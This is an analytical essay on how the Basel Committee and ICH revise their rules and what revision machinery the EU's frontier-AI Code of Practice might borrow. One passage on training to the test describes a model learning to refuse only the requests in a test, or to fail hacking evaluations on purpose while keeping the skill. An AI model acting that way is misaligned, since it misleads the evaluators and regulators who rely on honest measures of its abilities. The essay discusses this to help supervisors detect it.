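# How Basel and ICH Revise Their Rules, and What Safety Codes for Frontier AI Models Can Learn

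## Basel, ICH and the safety codes for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model might help an attacker build a weapon or break into computer networks, so governments and the companies that build the models have begun to write rules for assessing and limiting these risks. The rules become outdated quickly because models gain abilities that the drafters did not foresee, and tests that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones stop doing so. Someone then has to rewrite the rules, and probably again a year or two later.

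The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses. The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) writes guidelines on how to test medicines. Both write technical safety rules for many countries, and both have long experience of revising those rules as the industries they cover change.

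### The Basel Committee and the capital ratio

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten large industrial economies set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, some months after the collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany had disrupted currency and banking markets. According to the Committee's own history, its membership has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. All are central banks or bank supervisors, and no commercial banks are members. The Committee is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland.

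Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, so its standards depend on the members' promise to write them into national rules by a deadline the Committee sets. The standards are minimums, so a country may go further. The Charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality, yet countries well outside the membership also apply its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press.

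The best known of these standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and takes the first losses. A capital requirement fixes the minimum as a share of risk-weighted assets, meaning the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that stands for its riskiness. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, at a weight of 100%, and $100 million to home buyers, at a weight of 50%. With a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs

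0.08 × (1.00 × $100 million + 0.50 × $100 million) = $12 million.

If the rule-makers raise the weight on home loans to 100%, the same bank with the same loans needs $16 million in capital. A revision can therefore make the rules stricter without changing the 8%, by changing the weights, what counts as capital, or the method a bank uses to work out its weights.

Basel I, agreed in 1988, set the 8% ratio and gave banks until the end of 1992 to meet it. Basel II, issued in 2004, added supervisory review and public disclosure to the minimum requirement and widened the use of internal models, which are a bank's own statistical models for calculating how much capital it must hold. Basel III, which the Committee began to issue in 2010 after the financial crisis and completed in 2017, required more and better capital, added a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights, set minimum levels of liquidity,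 and limited how far internal models can lower a bank's capital requirement. The Committee has revised its rules more often than the numbering suggests. It amended Basel I several times before replacing it, and a 1996 amendment let banks use internal models for the first time, for their trading risks.

Groups of experts from the member institutions do the drafting, with task forces for matters that need prompt attention. The Committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. It submits major decisions to its oversight body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, for endorsement. Before adopting a standard, the Committee must consult the public, normally for 90 days, or 45 days for a technical amendment. It publishes each reply unless the respondent asks for confidentiality.

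### ICH, its five steps and its four procedures

ICH began in 1990 as an informal conference between the drug regulators and industry associations of the United States, Europe and Japan. It aimed to let companies use one set of studies in all three markets, rather than repeat human trials and animal tests for each regulator. Unlike in Basel, industry took part alongside the regulators from the start.

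In October 2015 the members turned the conference into an association under Swiss law, partly to separate more clearly what regulators decide from what industry decides. Lindström-Gommers (2016), as chair of the ICH Assembly, described the new rules in *ICH Reform*. All members sit in the Assembly, which works by consensus. It votes only in exceptional cases, and only regulators may vote on adopting a guideline. A smaller Management Committee oversees operations and recommends new topics. By June 2026 the association had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), a notice from the Swiss medicines regulator, Swissmedic.

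ICH has about 70 guidelines, each with a code letter for its field: Q for product quality, S for safety studies, E for efficacy and trials in people, and M for topics that cut across the others. E6, for example, covers good clinical practice, the rules for running a trial properly.

The US Food and Drug Administration's staff manual *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024) describes how a guideline moves from proposal to use. Each year, ICH members propose topics in the autumn, the Management Committee ranks them, and the Assembly decides in the spring. An informal working group then writes a short concept paper that describes the problem, lists the issues to resolve and estimates a timetable. Once the Management Committee has approved the paper, an expert working group forms, usually with the same people, and the five steps begin.

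1. The expert working group writes a draft on which all its members agree, and the lead experts sign it for their organisations.
2. The Assembly approves the draft, with industry taking part. The regulators then endorse it separately as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft in its own region and collects comments. The working group goes through the comments and settles the final wording, which the regulators' experts sign.
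4. The regulatory members of the Assembly adopt the guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law and procedures.

Regulators carry out the fifth step differently in each place. The FDA publishes the text as one of its own guidance documents, with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. In the European Union, the medicines agency's scientific committee endorses the text, and the agency usually publishes it six months before it applies, according to *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020). By then the substance is hard to change. The FDA allows its own editors only minor corrections, because any larger change would need fresh approval from every party. ICH published the final version of its guideline on stability testing, which covers how long a medicine keeps, on 26 November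 2026, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2026). Regulators can now start to implement it.

A new guideline goes through all five steps, which ICH calls the formal procedure. RAPS's textbook chapter *International Harmonization via ICH, WHO, and Other Global Initiatives* lists the other three procedures as questions and answers, revision, and maintenance. VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH* (2017), which preserves an older ICH introductory text, describes what each is for. Its account of the governing bodies predates the 2015 reform, but the names of the four procedures have not changed.

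A question-and-answer document (Q&A) helps readers interpret an existing guideline. The working group recommends whether the answers contain enough new material to need public consultation or can go straight to adoption. ICH uses the revision procedure when the science in a guideline is out of date, or when there is something to add but nothing to correct. In the latter case, ICH can put the new text in an addendum and leave the old wording unchanged. A revision goes through the same five steps as a new guideline. ICH numbers each revision, so E6(R3) is the third revision of E6.

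The maintenance procedure is narrower and suits guidelines that consist largely of lists and limits, such as Q3C, which sets a permitted daily exposure for each solvent that may remain in a medicine after manufacture. Under ICH's *Maintenance Procedure for Q3C*, a group or individual with new toxicity data can send a proposal to the ICH Secretariat, and the expert working group judges whether the data justify a change. Data from single-dose studies alone are not enough, and the group will not consider minor changes to a limit. A proposal the group accepts still goes out for public comment and back to the Assembly for adoption. ICH avoids arguing over scope and method because the guideline already specifies how to derive a limit from the data.

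### What counts as a safety code for frontier models

The most detailed official text is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every developer of such models (a "provider" in EU law). Its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose models carry what the law calls systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

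The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code is voluntary and creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. Signing it gives a developer a simple way to show that it meets those duties, and the AI Office then concentrates on whether the developer keeps to the Code. A developer that does not sign must satisfy the Act by other means. Article 56 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also allows the Commission to give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The Act can also be amended, and on 16 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted its position on a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in a text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated to the member states.

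In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents.

Developers also write their own codes, called Frameworks here, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. A company can rewrite its Framework on its own, though the state laws and the Code now put some conditions on how it does so.

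### Revision machinery and its six parts

Revision machinery means the standing arrangements for changing a code. It has six parts. The *trigger* is whatever starts a revision, such as a calendar date, a crisis or new data. The *drafter* writes the new text. The *decision rule* sets who must agree before the text is adopted. An *interim instrument* is an instruction that applies while the full revision is under way. The *effective date* is the day the new text starts to apply, often years after adoption. The *adoption check* is the way to find out whether those who accepted the new text have put it into force.

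| Part | Basel Committee | ICH | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Committee's own work programme | Yearly call for topics; new data, for maintenance | AI Office review at least every two years |
| Drafter | Experts from central banks and supervisors | Experts from regulators and industry | Thirteen independent experts, for the 2025 text |
| Decision rule | Consensus; governors endorse major decisions | Consensus; failing that, a vote of regulators only | Commission and member states assess adequacy; each developer decides whether to sign |
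| Interim instrument | Interim standards | Q&A documents, for interpretation only | Commission guidelines, on the scope of the Act's duties |
| Effective date | One deadline for all members | Each regulator's own date | Dates in the AI Act, for the 2025 text |
| Adoption check | Progress reports and peer reviews | Entry conditions; an outside study of uptake | AI Office monitors signatories |

The row for interim instruments is the loosest fit. Basel has a true example. In 2012 the Committee issued an interim rule on banks' exposures to central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade, and in 2014 it issued the revised version. None of ICH's four procedures is designed for issuing interim rules. A Q&A document comes nearest, but it can only explain a guideline, so it is little help when the guideline itself is wrong. The Commission's guidelines have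 a similar limit, since they clarify which models and companies fall under the Act but do not change the Code's content.

Effective dates also work differently under the Code, because the law set them before the text was ready. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the Code came out. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. A later version of the Code would need its own dates.

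Basel has the most developed arrangements for monitoring adoption. Since 2012 the Committee has run a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which publishes reports on members' progress twice a year and sends teams of peers to compare each member's rules with the standard. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules, and many members amended their rules during the reviews. This is decent evidence that the checks have an effect, although it comes from the Committee's own account.

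ICH relies more on entry conditions. When Lindström-Gommers described the reformed association in 2016, a regulator had to implement three guidelines before it could join: those on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice. After joining, members were simply expected to implement the rest. According to *ICH Wraps Up Organizational Changes To Deliver On Global Initiative Promise* (2018) in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, ICH later arranged for an independent third party to study how far old and new members had implemented the guidelines.

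"Adoption" means something different for the Code than for Basel and ICH. Public authorities adopt Basel and ICH texts, then impose them on banks or drug companies that have no say in whether the rules apply to them. The Code is adopted by the companies it covers, which sign it themselves. A supervisor that falls behind on a Basel standard has to face the other members three times a year and keeps regulating its banks in the meantime. A developer that dislikes a new version of the Code may be able to withhold its signature and argue its case under the Act alone, so whoever revises the Code has to think about keeping the signatories as well as getting the text right.

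## Four ways a safety rule goes out of date

To revise a code well, its drafters have to know how the old version went wrong. A safety rule can go out of date in four ways. The thing it regulates may change until the rule no longer fits. The measuring tool may become unreliable, so that a pass or a fail no longer means much. Harm may arrive by a route the drafters did not expect, or more easily than they assumed. And the regulated firms may find ways to meet the rule on paper without becoming any safer.

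Each way a rule goes out of date leaves different evidence. A supervisor who watches only for accidents will miss a worn-out test. Relying only on the numbers that firms report will miss adaptation, because adaptation makes those numbers look good.

### The regulated thing changes

ICH finalised E6, its guideline on good clinical practice, in May 1996, when trials ran mostly on paper. Hospital staff wrote down the results, and a monitor from the company running the trial visited to compare the reported figures with the patients' records. Electronic data capture was just beginning, and monitoring a trial from a distance was impractical, according to a history of the guideline by The CRC Toolkit, a training site for trial staff.

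Suppose patients in a newer trial stay at home and record their symptoms on a phone, which sends the entries to a central database. A monitor who visits the hospital can check very little, because most of the data never went there. The risks are in the software, which might let the wrong person alter an entry or fail to keep the original. A statistician with the whole database might also notice that one hospital's blood pressure readings are suspiciously alike, which a monitor at that hospital could easily miss. A company could follow the 1996 approach faithfully, at great expense, and still check the wrong things.

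ICH first tried to modernise E6, its guideline for good clinical practice, with a 2016 addendum meant to let companies use new approaches to designing, overseeing and documenting trials. The addendum covered electronic records and let companies concentrate their monitoring on the biggest risks, but The CRC Toolkit criticises it for adding text to a structure that ICH had built for paper. At a European Medicines Agency (EMA) workshop on the guideline in June 2020, a speaker argued that it was time to rethink how trials are conducted. ICH rewrote the guideline to cover new trial designs and technology, and to match the amount of checking more closely to the risk, according to the UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2023). The result, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), consists of a set of principles and two annexes.

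The evidence that E6 was out of date came from complaints rather than measurements. People who ran and inspected trials noticed that it fitted their work badly. Such complaints build up slowly and are easy to discount, since a company that finds a rule old-fashioned may simply want less work. These were more convincing because regulators made them too.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations has aged for a similar reason. The threshold uses the amount of computation in training ("compute") as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure. But the most advanced models keep getting larger while the threshold stays the same.

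In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the Code's drafters said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. The threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, they wrote, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), published the same month, put the number of models already above the threshold at about 33.

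These figures are not quite comparable. The drafters counted developers and Prović counted models, so a company with four large models counts once in the first figure and four times in the second. The 33 models might therefore come from not many more than 15 companies. The forecast of hundreds is much harder to reconcile with the drafters' assumption. If the forecast is right, companies whose models are a generation or two behind the frontier will also have to do the full risk assessments meant for frontier models, and the AI Office will have to spread its staff over all of them. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

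This kind of ageing is easy to detect, since anyone with a list of large models can count how many are over the threshold. But the count is informative only because the drafters disclosed how many developers they had in mind. Without that number, we couldn't tell whether 33 models was too many or too few.

### The measuring tool wears out

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of 500 programming tasks for comparing models. The tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies automatic tests it has not seen. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older collection, three to each problem, and keeping the sound ones. Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models.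 The benchmark also mattered for safety, because OpenAI tracks how well its models program under its Preparedness Framework.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models had stopped improving or the benchmark could no longer measure their improvement. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

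They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Often the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests required a particular function name, so a model that wrote a working function under another name failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

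Some models were also passing problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized parts of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The projects are public, and developers train on public code, so the models may well have seen the answers. By then the score reflected an unknown mix of programming skill and memory.

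OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, but later had to audit that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An automated process with a researcher's final judgment flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, while human engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of benchmarks on which its models compete, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs the original benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

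SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both had many broken tasks, but their scores gave contradictory signals. Progress on Verified had stalled, which at least hinted at a problem. On Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looks like rapid progress on a healthy benchmark. Checking individual failures to see whether the model or the test was at fault exposed the problem in both cases. This takes a lot of skilled labour, although OpenAI points out that AI agents can now do part of it.

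### The threat changes

Basel I dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. The Committee knew this was incomplete, and its 1988 text mentioned other risks, such as changes in interest rates (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014, *Basel III A*). As banking grew more complex in the 1990s, banks could increasingly lose capital in ways that had little to do with unpaid loans. The 1996 amendment required banks to hold capital against trading losses. Financial crises in Asia and Russia and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, then added to worries that Basel I was too crude, and the Committee proposed a replacement in 1999.

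Rules for frontier models rest on a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with a model and by what steps. For cyberattacks, that account depends largely on how much skill and labour an attacker needs, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to limit access to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first.

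The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three attempts out of ten, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The results show that a small, badly defended company can no longer count on an attacker needing days of expert work, but not that the model could break into a well-defended one, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

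Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses public evidence to estimate the size of the jump. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview's score with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known software weakness into a working attack.

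The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

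People who rely on the trend will predict a jump like this too late. Signatories of the EU Code have to estimate in their Frameworks when their models will reach the next level of risk. A developer that had extended a straight line through earlier results in exploit development would have predicted this level about seven months later than it arrived.

The jump could also have gone unnoticed for a while, because older tests were reaching their limits at the same time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks used to compare them. Newer, harder benchmarks made the gap clear. AISI expects its own undefended test networks to stop separating the strongest models soon, and plans to add defences to them. A body that reviews its threat model only when its usual tests show something new may therefore be relying on tests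 that can no longer detect a change.

### Firms adapt to the rule

Basel I sorted assets into five classes, with weights of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Every corporate loan had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a solid multinational or a struggling family business. Banks generally regard shareholders' money as more expensive than deposits or debt, so they saw the capital requirement as a kind of tax. Relative to the risk, that tax was heaviest on their safest loans.

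A bank with $100 million in corporate loans, half to very safe companies and half to weaker ones, needs $8 million in capital. Suppose that in a bad year the safe half loses 1% of its value and the weak half loses 9%. The bank loses $0.5 million plus $4.5 million, or $5 million, and has $3 million of its capital left.

Now the bank sells the safe half of its loans. The requirement on the remaining $50 million is $4 million, but the bank has kept the loans that go wrong, so a bad year still costs it $4.5 million. The sale has halved its capital requirement but cut its bad-year loss by only a tenth, and if the bank holds only the minimum, a bad year now wipes it out.

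An outright sale at least moves some risk to the buyer. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) described ways for a bank to keep nearly all of it. The bank sells its safe loans to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company it has set up to buy them. The vehicle raises $48 million by selling securities to investors and borrows the other $2 million from the bank, which agrees to take the first losses. The US version of Basel I required a full dollar of capital for every dollar of this first-loss loan, so the bank's total requirement was $4 million plus $2 million. In a bad year the safe loans lose $0.5 million, and the bank still bears the whole loss because it is less than $2 million. If the vehicle made the safe loans itself, so that the bank never owned them, the capital required for the first-loss loan fell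 from 100% to 8%, or $160,000.

Later, banks made heavy use of short-term credit lines. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, vehicles that bought assets lasting three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, debt that fell due within about 30 days. The conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old, and the bank promised to repay the investors if the conduit could not. Formally, the promise lapsed if the assets defaulted, but the contracts defined default so that the paper almost always came due first. For this promise, banks needed at most a tenth of the capital that the same assets would have required on their own books.

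| Arrangement | Capital requirement ($ million) | Bank's loss in a bad year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps all the loans | 8 | 5 |
| Bank sells the safe half outright | 4 | 4.5 |
| Vehicle buys the safe half, bank covers the first $2 million of losses | 6 | 5 |
| Vehicle makes the safe loans itself, with the same cover | 4.16 | 5 |
| Conduit holds the safe half, bank provides a credit line | at most 4.4 | 5 |

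Conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in July 2007. In August investors stopped renewing it, and the banks had to honour their promises. Investors with this kind of guarantee got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

Banks set up these vehicles largely because of the capital rule, though probably not only for that reason, since selling loans to investors can also be a cheaper way of raising money. Growth in the market stalled in 2001, when regulators were considering a higher charge for the guarantees, and resumed after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where the rules did not allow the capital saving, did not set up conduits.

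Arbitrage of this kind is hard to see because the official measure improves. The average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, which was partly a success for Basel I. But Jackson and colleagues give the example of a bank with a ratio of 12%. Its ratio rises to 15% if it sells some loans and gives up all the risk, but also if it has a vehicle make the loans and keeps most of the risk. No one could tell the two cases apart from the ratio alone. To measure the scale of it, Federal Reserve staff had to add up the securities and commercial paper that the ten largest US banking groups had issued through such programmes. In March 1998 these came to more than $200 billion, on average over a quarter of the groups' loans.

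Repairs can also open new gaps. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), capital rules and the methods of getting round them have developed almost in lockstep. After the 1996 amendment on trading risk, for example, a three-month loan to a first-class company required 8% in capital. If the bank instead bought the company's three-month commercial paper and held it for trading, the charge for the company's own risk could be as low as 0.25%.

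For frontier models, the obvious form of adaptation is training to the test. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble an evaluation until its score changes, while the ability or behaviour the evaluation is supposed to measure stays much the same. For example, a model tested on whether it refuses criminal requests may learn to refuse the kinds of request in the test and little else. In a test of hacking ability, where a low score is better, a model may learn to fail familiar types of question but keep the underlying skill.

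Adaptation can be unintentional. The models that memorized SWE-bench Verified had probably just been trained on a lot of public code. The result is the same for a supervisor, who can check for adaptation by comparing the reported score with one from an equivalent test that the developer has not seen. A large gap suggests adaptation, whereas broken questions would probably make both scores misleading.

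### Opposite repairs to the same threshold

The 10^25 threshold is going out of date in two ways at once. Models have grown, so it catches too many of them, and the natural fix is to raise it. But it also gives developers a reason to get under it, and the natural fix for that is to lower it.

The easiest way to stay under the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that a narrow way of counting compute would leave out the teacher. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a teacher that it never releases, then 5 × 10^24 on a smaller model that learns from it. If only the smaller model's own training counts, it is at half the 10^25 threshold, although it may have picked up much of the teacher's ability. Raising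 the threshold to 10^26 would free many older models from duties that make little sense for them, but would leave the distilled model even further below it. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover the distilled model, along with many others that nobody is worried about.

A better repair is to change which compute counts before changing the threshold. Casper and colleagues would include all the compute a developer uses to produce the final model, which puts the distilled model at 2.05 × 10^26, above even the higher threshold. Existing counting methods differ on whether to include the teacher's training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended a method that leaves it out, while the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines included it.

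Counting compute more fully raises the totals of honest developers too, so the threshold has to rise further to exempt the same number of models. The total for a tiny phone model distilled from an enormous teacher would also include the teacher's compute, even though the small model would lack most of the teacher's abilities. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit both the threshold and the counting rules every three to six months, partly because the relation between compute and ability keeps shifting.

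As another solution, the Code's drafters suggested adding criteria based on what a model can do. This would deal with both the phone model and the distilled one. But a regulator would then need evaluations to decide which models the rules cover, and evaluations go out of date too, as SWE-bench Pro did within months.

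## How long a revision takes and where the time goes

A better rule makes no difference until firms have to follow it. A revision therefore has five stages, from the day the old rule becomes inadequate to the day its replacement applies in full. *Noticing* lasts until the people in charge of the rule recognise the fault. *Agreeing to act* ends with a formal decision to revise, and *drafting and consultation* ends with a final text. During *adoption*, each country turns that text into its own rule, and during *transition*, firms get time to comply.

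The table gives dates for these stages in four revisions and in the EU Code, which was a first version and so had no earlier text to revise. The stages overlap in practice, and the dates for noticing are the most approximate.

| Rule | Noticing | Agreeing to act | Drafting and consultation | Adoption | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II | Capital arbitrage, measured by 1998 | Proposal, June 1999 | June 1999 to June 2004 | EU in 2006; US in December 2007 | EU from 2007; first large US banks in 2014 |
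| Basel III, final reforms | Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Work on capital calculations, from 2011 | To December 2017; market risk to January 2019 | Due January 2023; EU in 2024; US still open in early December 2026 | EU from January 2025; UK from January 2027; some parts phased in over five years |
| Basel cryptoasset standard | Discussion paper, December 2019 | First consultation, June 2021 | June 2021 to December 2022; amended July 2024 | Due January 2025, then January 2026; US and UK declined | None beyond the due date |
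| ICH E6(R3) | Complaints about the 2016 addendum | Concept paper, November 2019 | November 2019 to 6 January 2025; public draft May 2023 | EU in July 2025; US in September 2025 | Each regulator's own date |
| EU Code | Not applicable | AI Act in force, August 2024 | About nine months, to July 2025 | Developers sign, from August 2025 | Fines from August 2026; older models by August 2027 |

ICH and the Basel Committee lose time at different stages. ICH took more than five years to write E6(R3), but the EU applied it within about six months. The Basel Committee wrote its cryptoasset standard in 18 months, but four years after finalizing it, two of the most important members still do not apply it.

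Part of the reason is that drug companies help write ICH's guidelines, so they mostly raise objections while the text is still open. Commercial banks can only respond to the Basel Committee's consultations, but they get a second chance, often a better one, when each country writes the standard into its own rules. The law also matters, because the FDA can put an ICH guideline into effect by publishing it as guidance, whereas the EU had to pass legislation through its Parliament and Council to apply the final Basel III reforms.

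### Before the drafting starts

It is rarely possible to tell how long a problem with a rule went unnoticed, because nobody records the day on which the rule began to fail. In September 2008 the Basel Committee published its principles for managing liquidity risk, the risk that a bank runs short of cash. Almost eighteen years later, in May 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consider whether those principles needed targeted updates. The delay may have done little harm, since broad principles go out of date slowly and the Committee had added numerical liquidity rules in the meantime. But nothing obliged anyone to look sooner. The Committee does have an arrangement to periodically review its method of identifying global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure could damage the world's financial system, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

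The calendar alone can delay a decision to act. ICH calls for new topics only once a year, in autumn, so a regulator who notices a fault in December must wait about ten months to propose a revision. Unless ICH makes an exception, the decision comes the following spring, roughly a year and a half after the regulator noticed the fault. That delay is tolerable for a guideline on how long tablets keep.

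### Drafting and consultation

The Basel Committee describes the work behind Basel II as "almost six years of intensive preparation". Five of those years came after the first public proposal. The Committee published three rounds of proposals and consulted banks, supervisors and central banks at length, because the new rules would let banks use their own models for credit risk and every choice of formula changed some banks' capital requirements.

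ICH spent its time differently on E6(R3). About two-thirds of it went by before outsiders could comment on a complete draft. The public draft came about three and a half years after the concept paper, and the final text came 20 months after that. The pandemic fell during the first phase, but that phase would have been long anyway, because every member of the expert working group has to agree before a draft appears.

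Drafting can go much faster. The AI Office started work on the EU Code at the end of September 2024 and, after three public drafts, published the final text on 10 July 2025. The AI Act's deadline was 2 May, so the Code was ten weeks late, but it still came out about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

The fastest route in the Basel system is the technical amendment. The Committee proposed a batch of these, on credit risk and cryptoassets, in July 2024 and finalised them unchanged four months later, on 27 November, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes finalised technical amendments to rules on credit risk* (2024). It then gave its members up to three years to put most of them into effect. A reform that sped up only the drafting would not shorten this implementation period, which here is up to nine times as long.

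The comparison with the Code needs care because a change in the Basel text forces thousands of banks to alter software, data and reports, while the Code's drafters had no existing systems to worry about. That will change with a second version, since signatories will have already built something around the first.

### The final Basel III reforms

The Basel Committee finished most of Basel III in December 2017 and the last part, on the market risk of trading, in January 2019. One of the reforms stops banks from using internal models to lower their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would produce. Countries were to apply the reforms from January 2022. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the governors who oversee the Committee postponed the start to January 2023, with some elements phased in over the following five years.

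How well adoption is going depends on what one counts. The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk (losses from failed processes, fraud and the like) were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. The market risk rules were in effect in nearly 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that only about a third of jurisdictions had all the revised standards in place on that date. Seven of the 28 jurisdictions did not yet have even draft rules for at least one of the eight revised standards.

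In March 2026 the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the standards "or will shortly implement" them. Such plans have slipped before. In mid-2024, according to Risk & Compliance's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024), the members that were still behind said they would finish in 2025.

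The EU passed its legislation in 2024 and has applied most of the reforms since 1 January 2025. It has twice delayed the market risk part, first to 2026 and then to 2027, because it did not want European trading desks to face the new rules before American ones did. In January 2025 the Bank of England moved the British start date to 1 January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. Part of the British rules on market risk models will start a year after that.

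The United States has been the slowest of the three. Its agencies proposed a rule in July 2023 but never finished it, after banks campaigned fiercely against it. In March 2026 they issued three new proposals, which formally rescind the 2023 one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) expected the new package to reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks, but said capital would stay well above its level before the financial crisis. Comments closed on 18 June.

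The 2026 proposal also gave no date for banks to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that risk teams inside banks struggle to get money for a project that has no deadline. A start date therefore helps years before it arrives, because it lets the people who must do the work ask for a budget. Industry groups wanted banks to start no earlier than 2028, according to *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026).

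On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete the rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), and it had scheduled the Board's vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The vote would come nine years after the Basel Committee published the text, and a 2028 start would make the gap ten years.

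Such delays spread from one country to another. A country that applies a costly rule before its competitors puts its own firms at a disadvantage, at least for a while, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The largest market can therefore delay everyone else without voting against the standard. Once the Americans have settled their rule, the Europeans and the British lose their main excuse for waiting.

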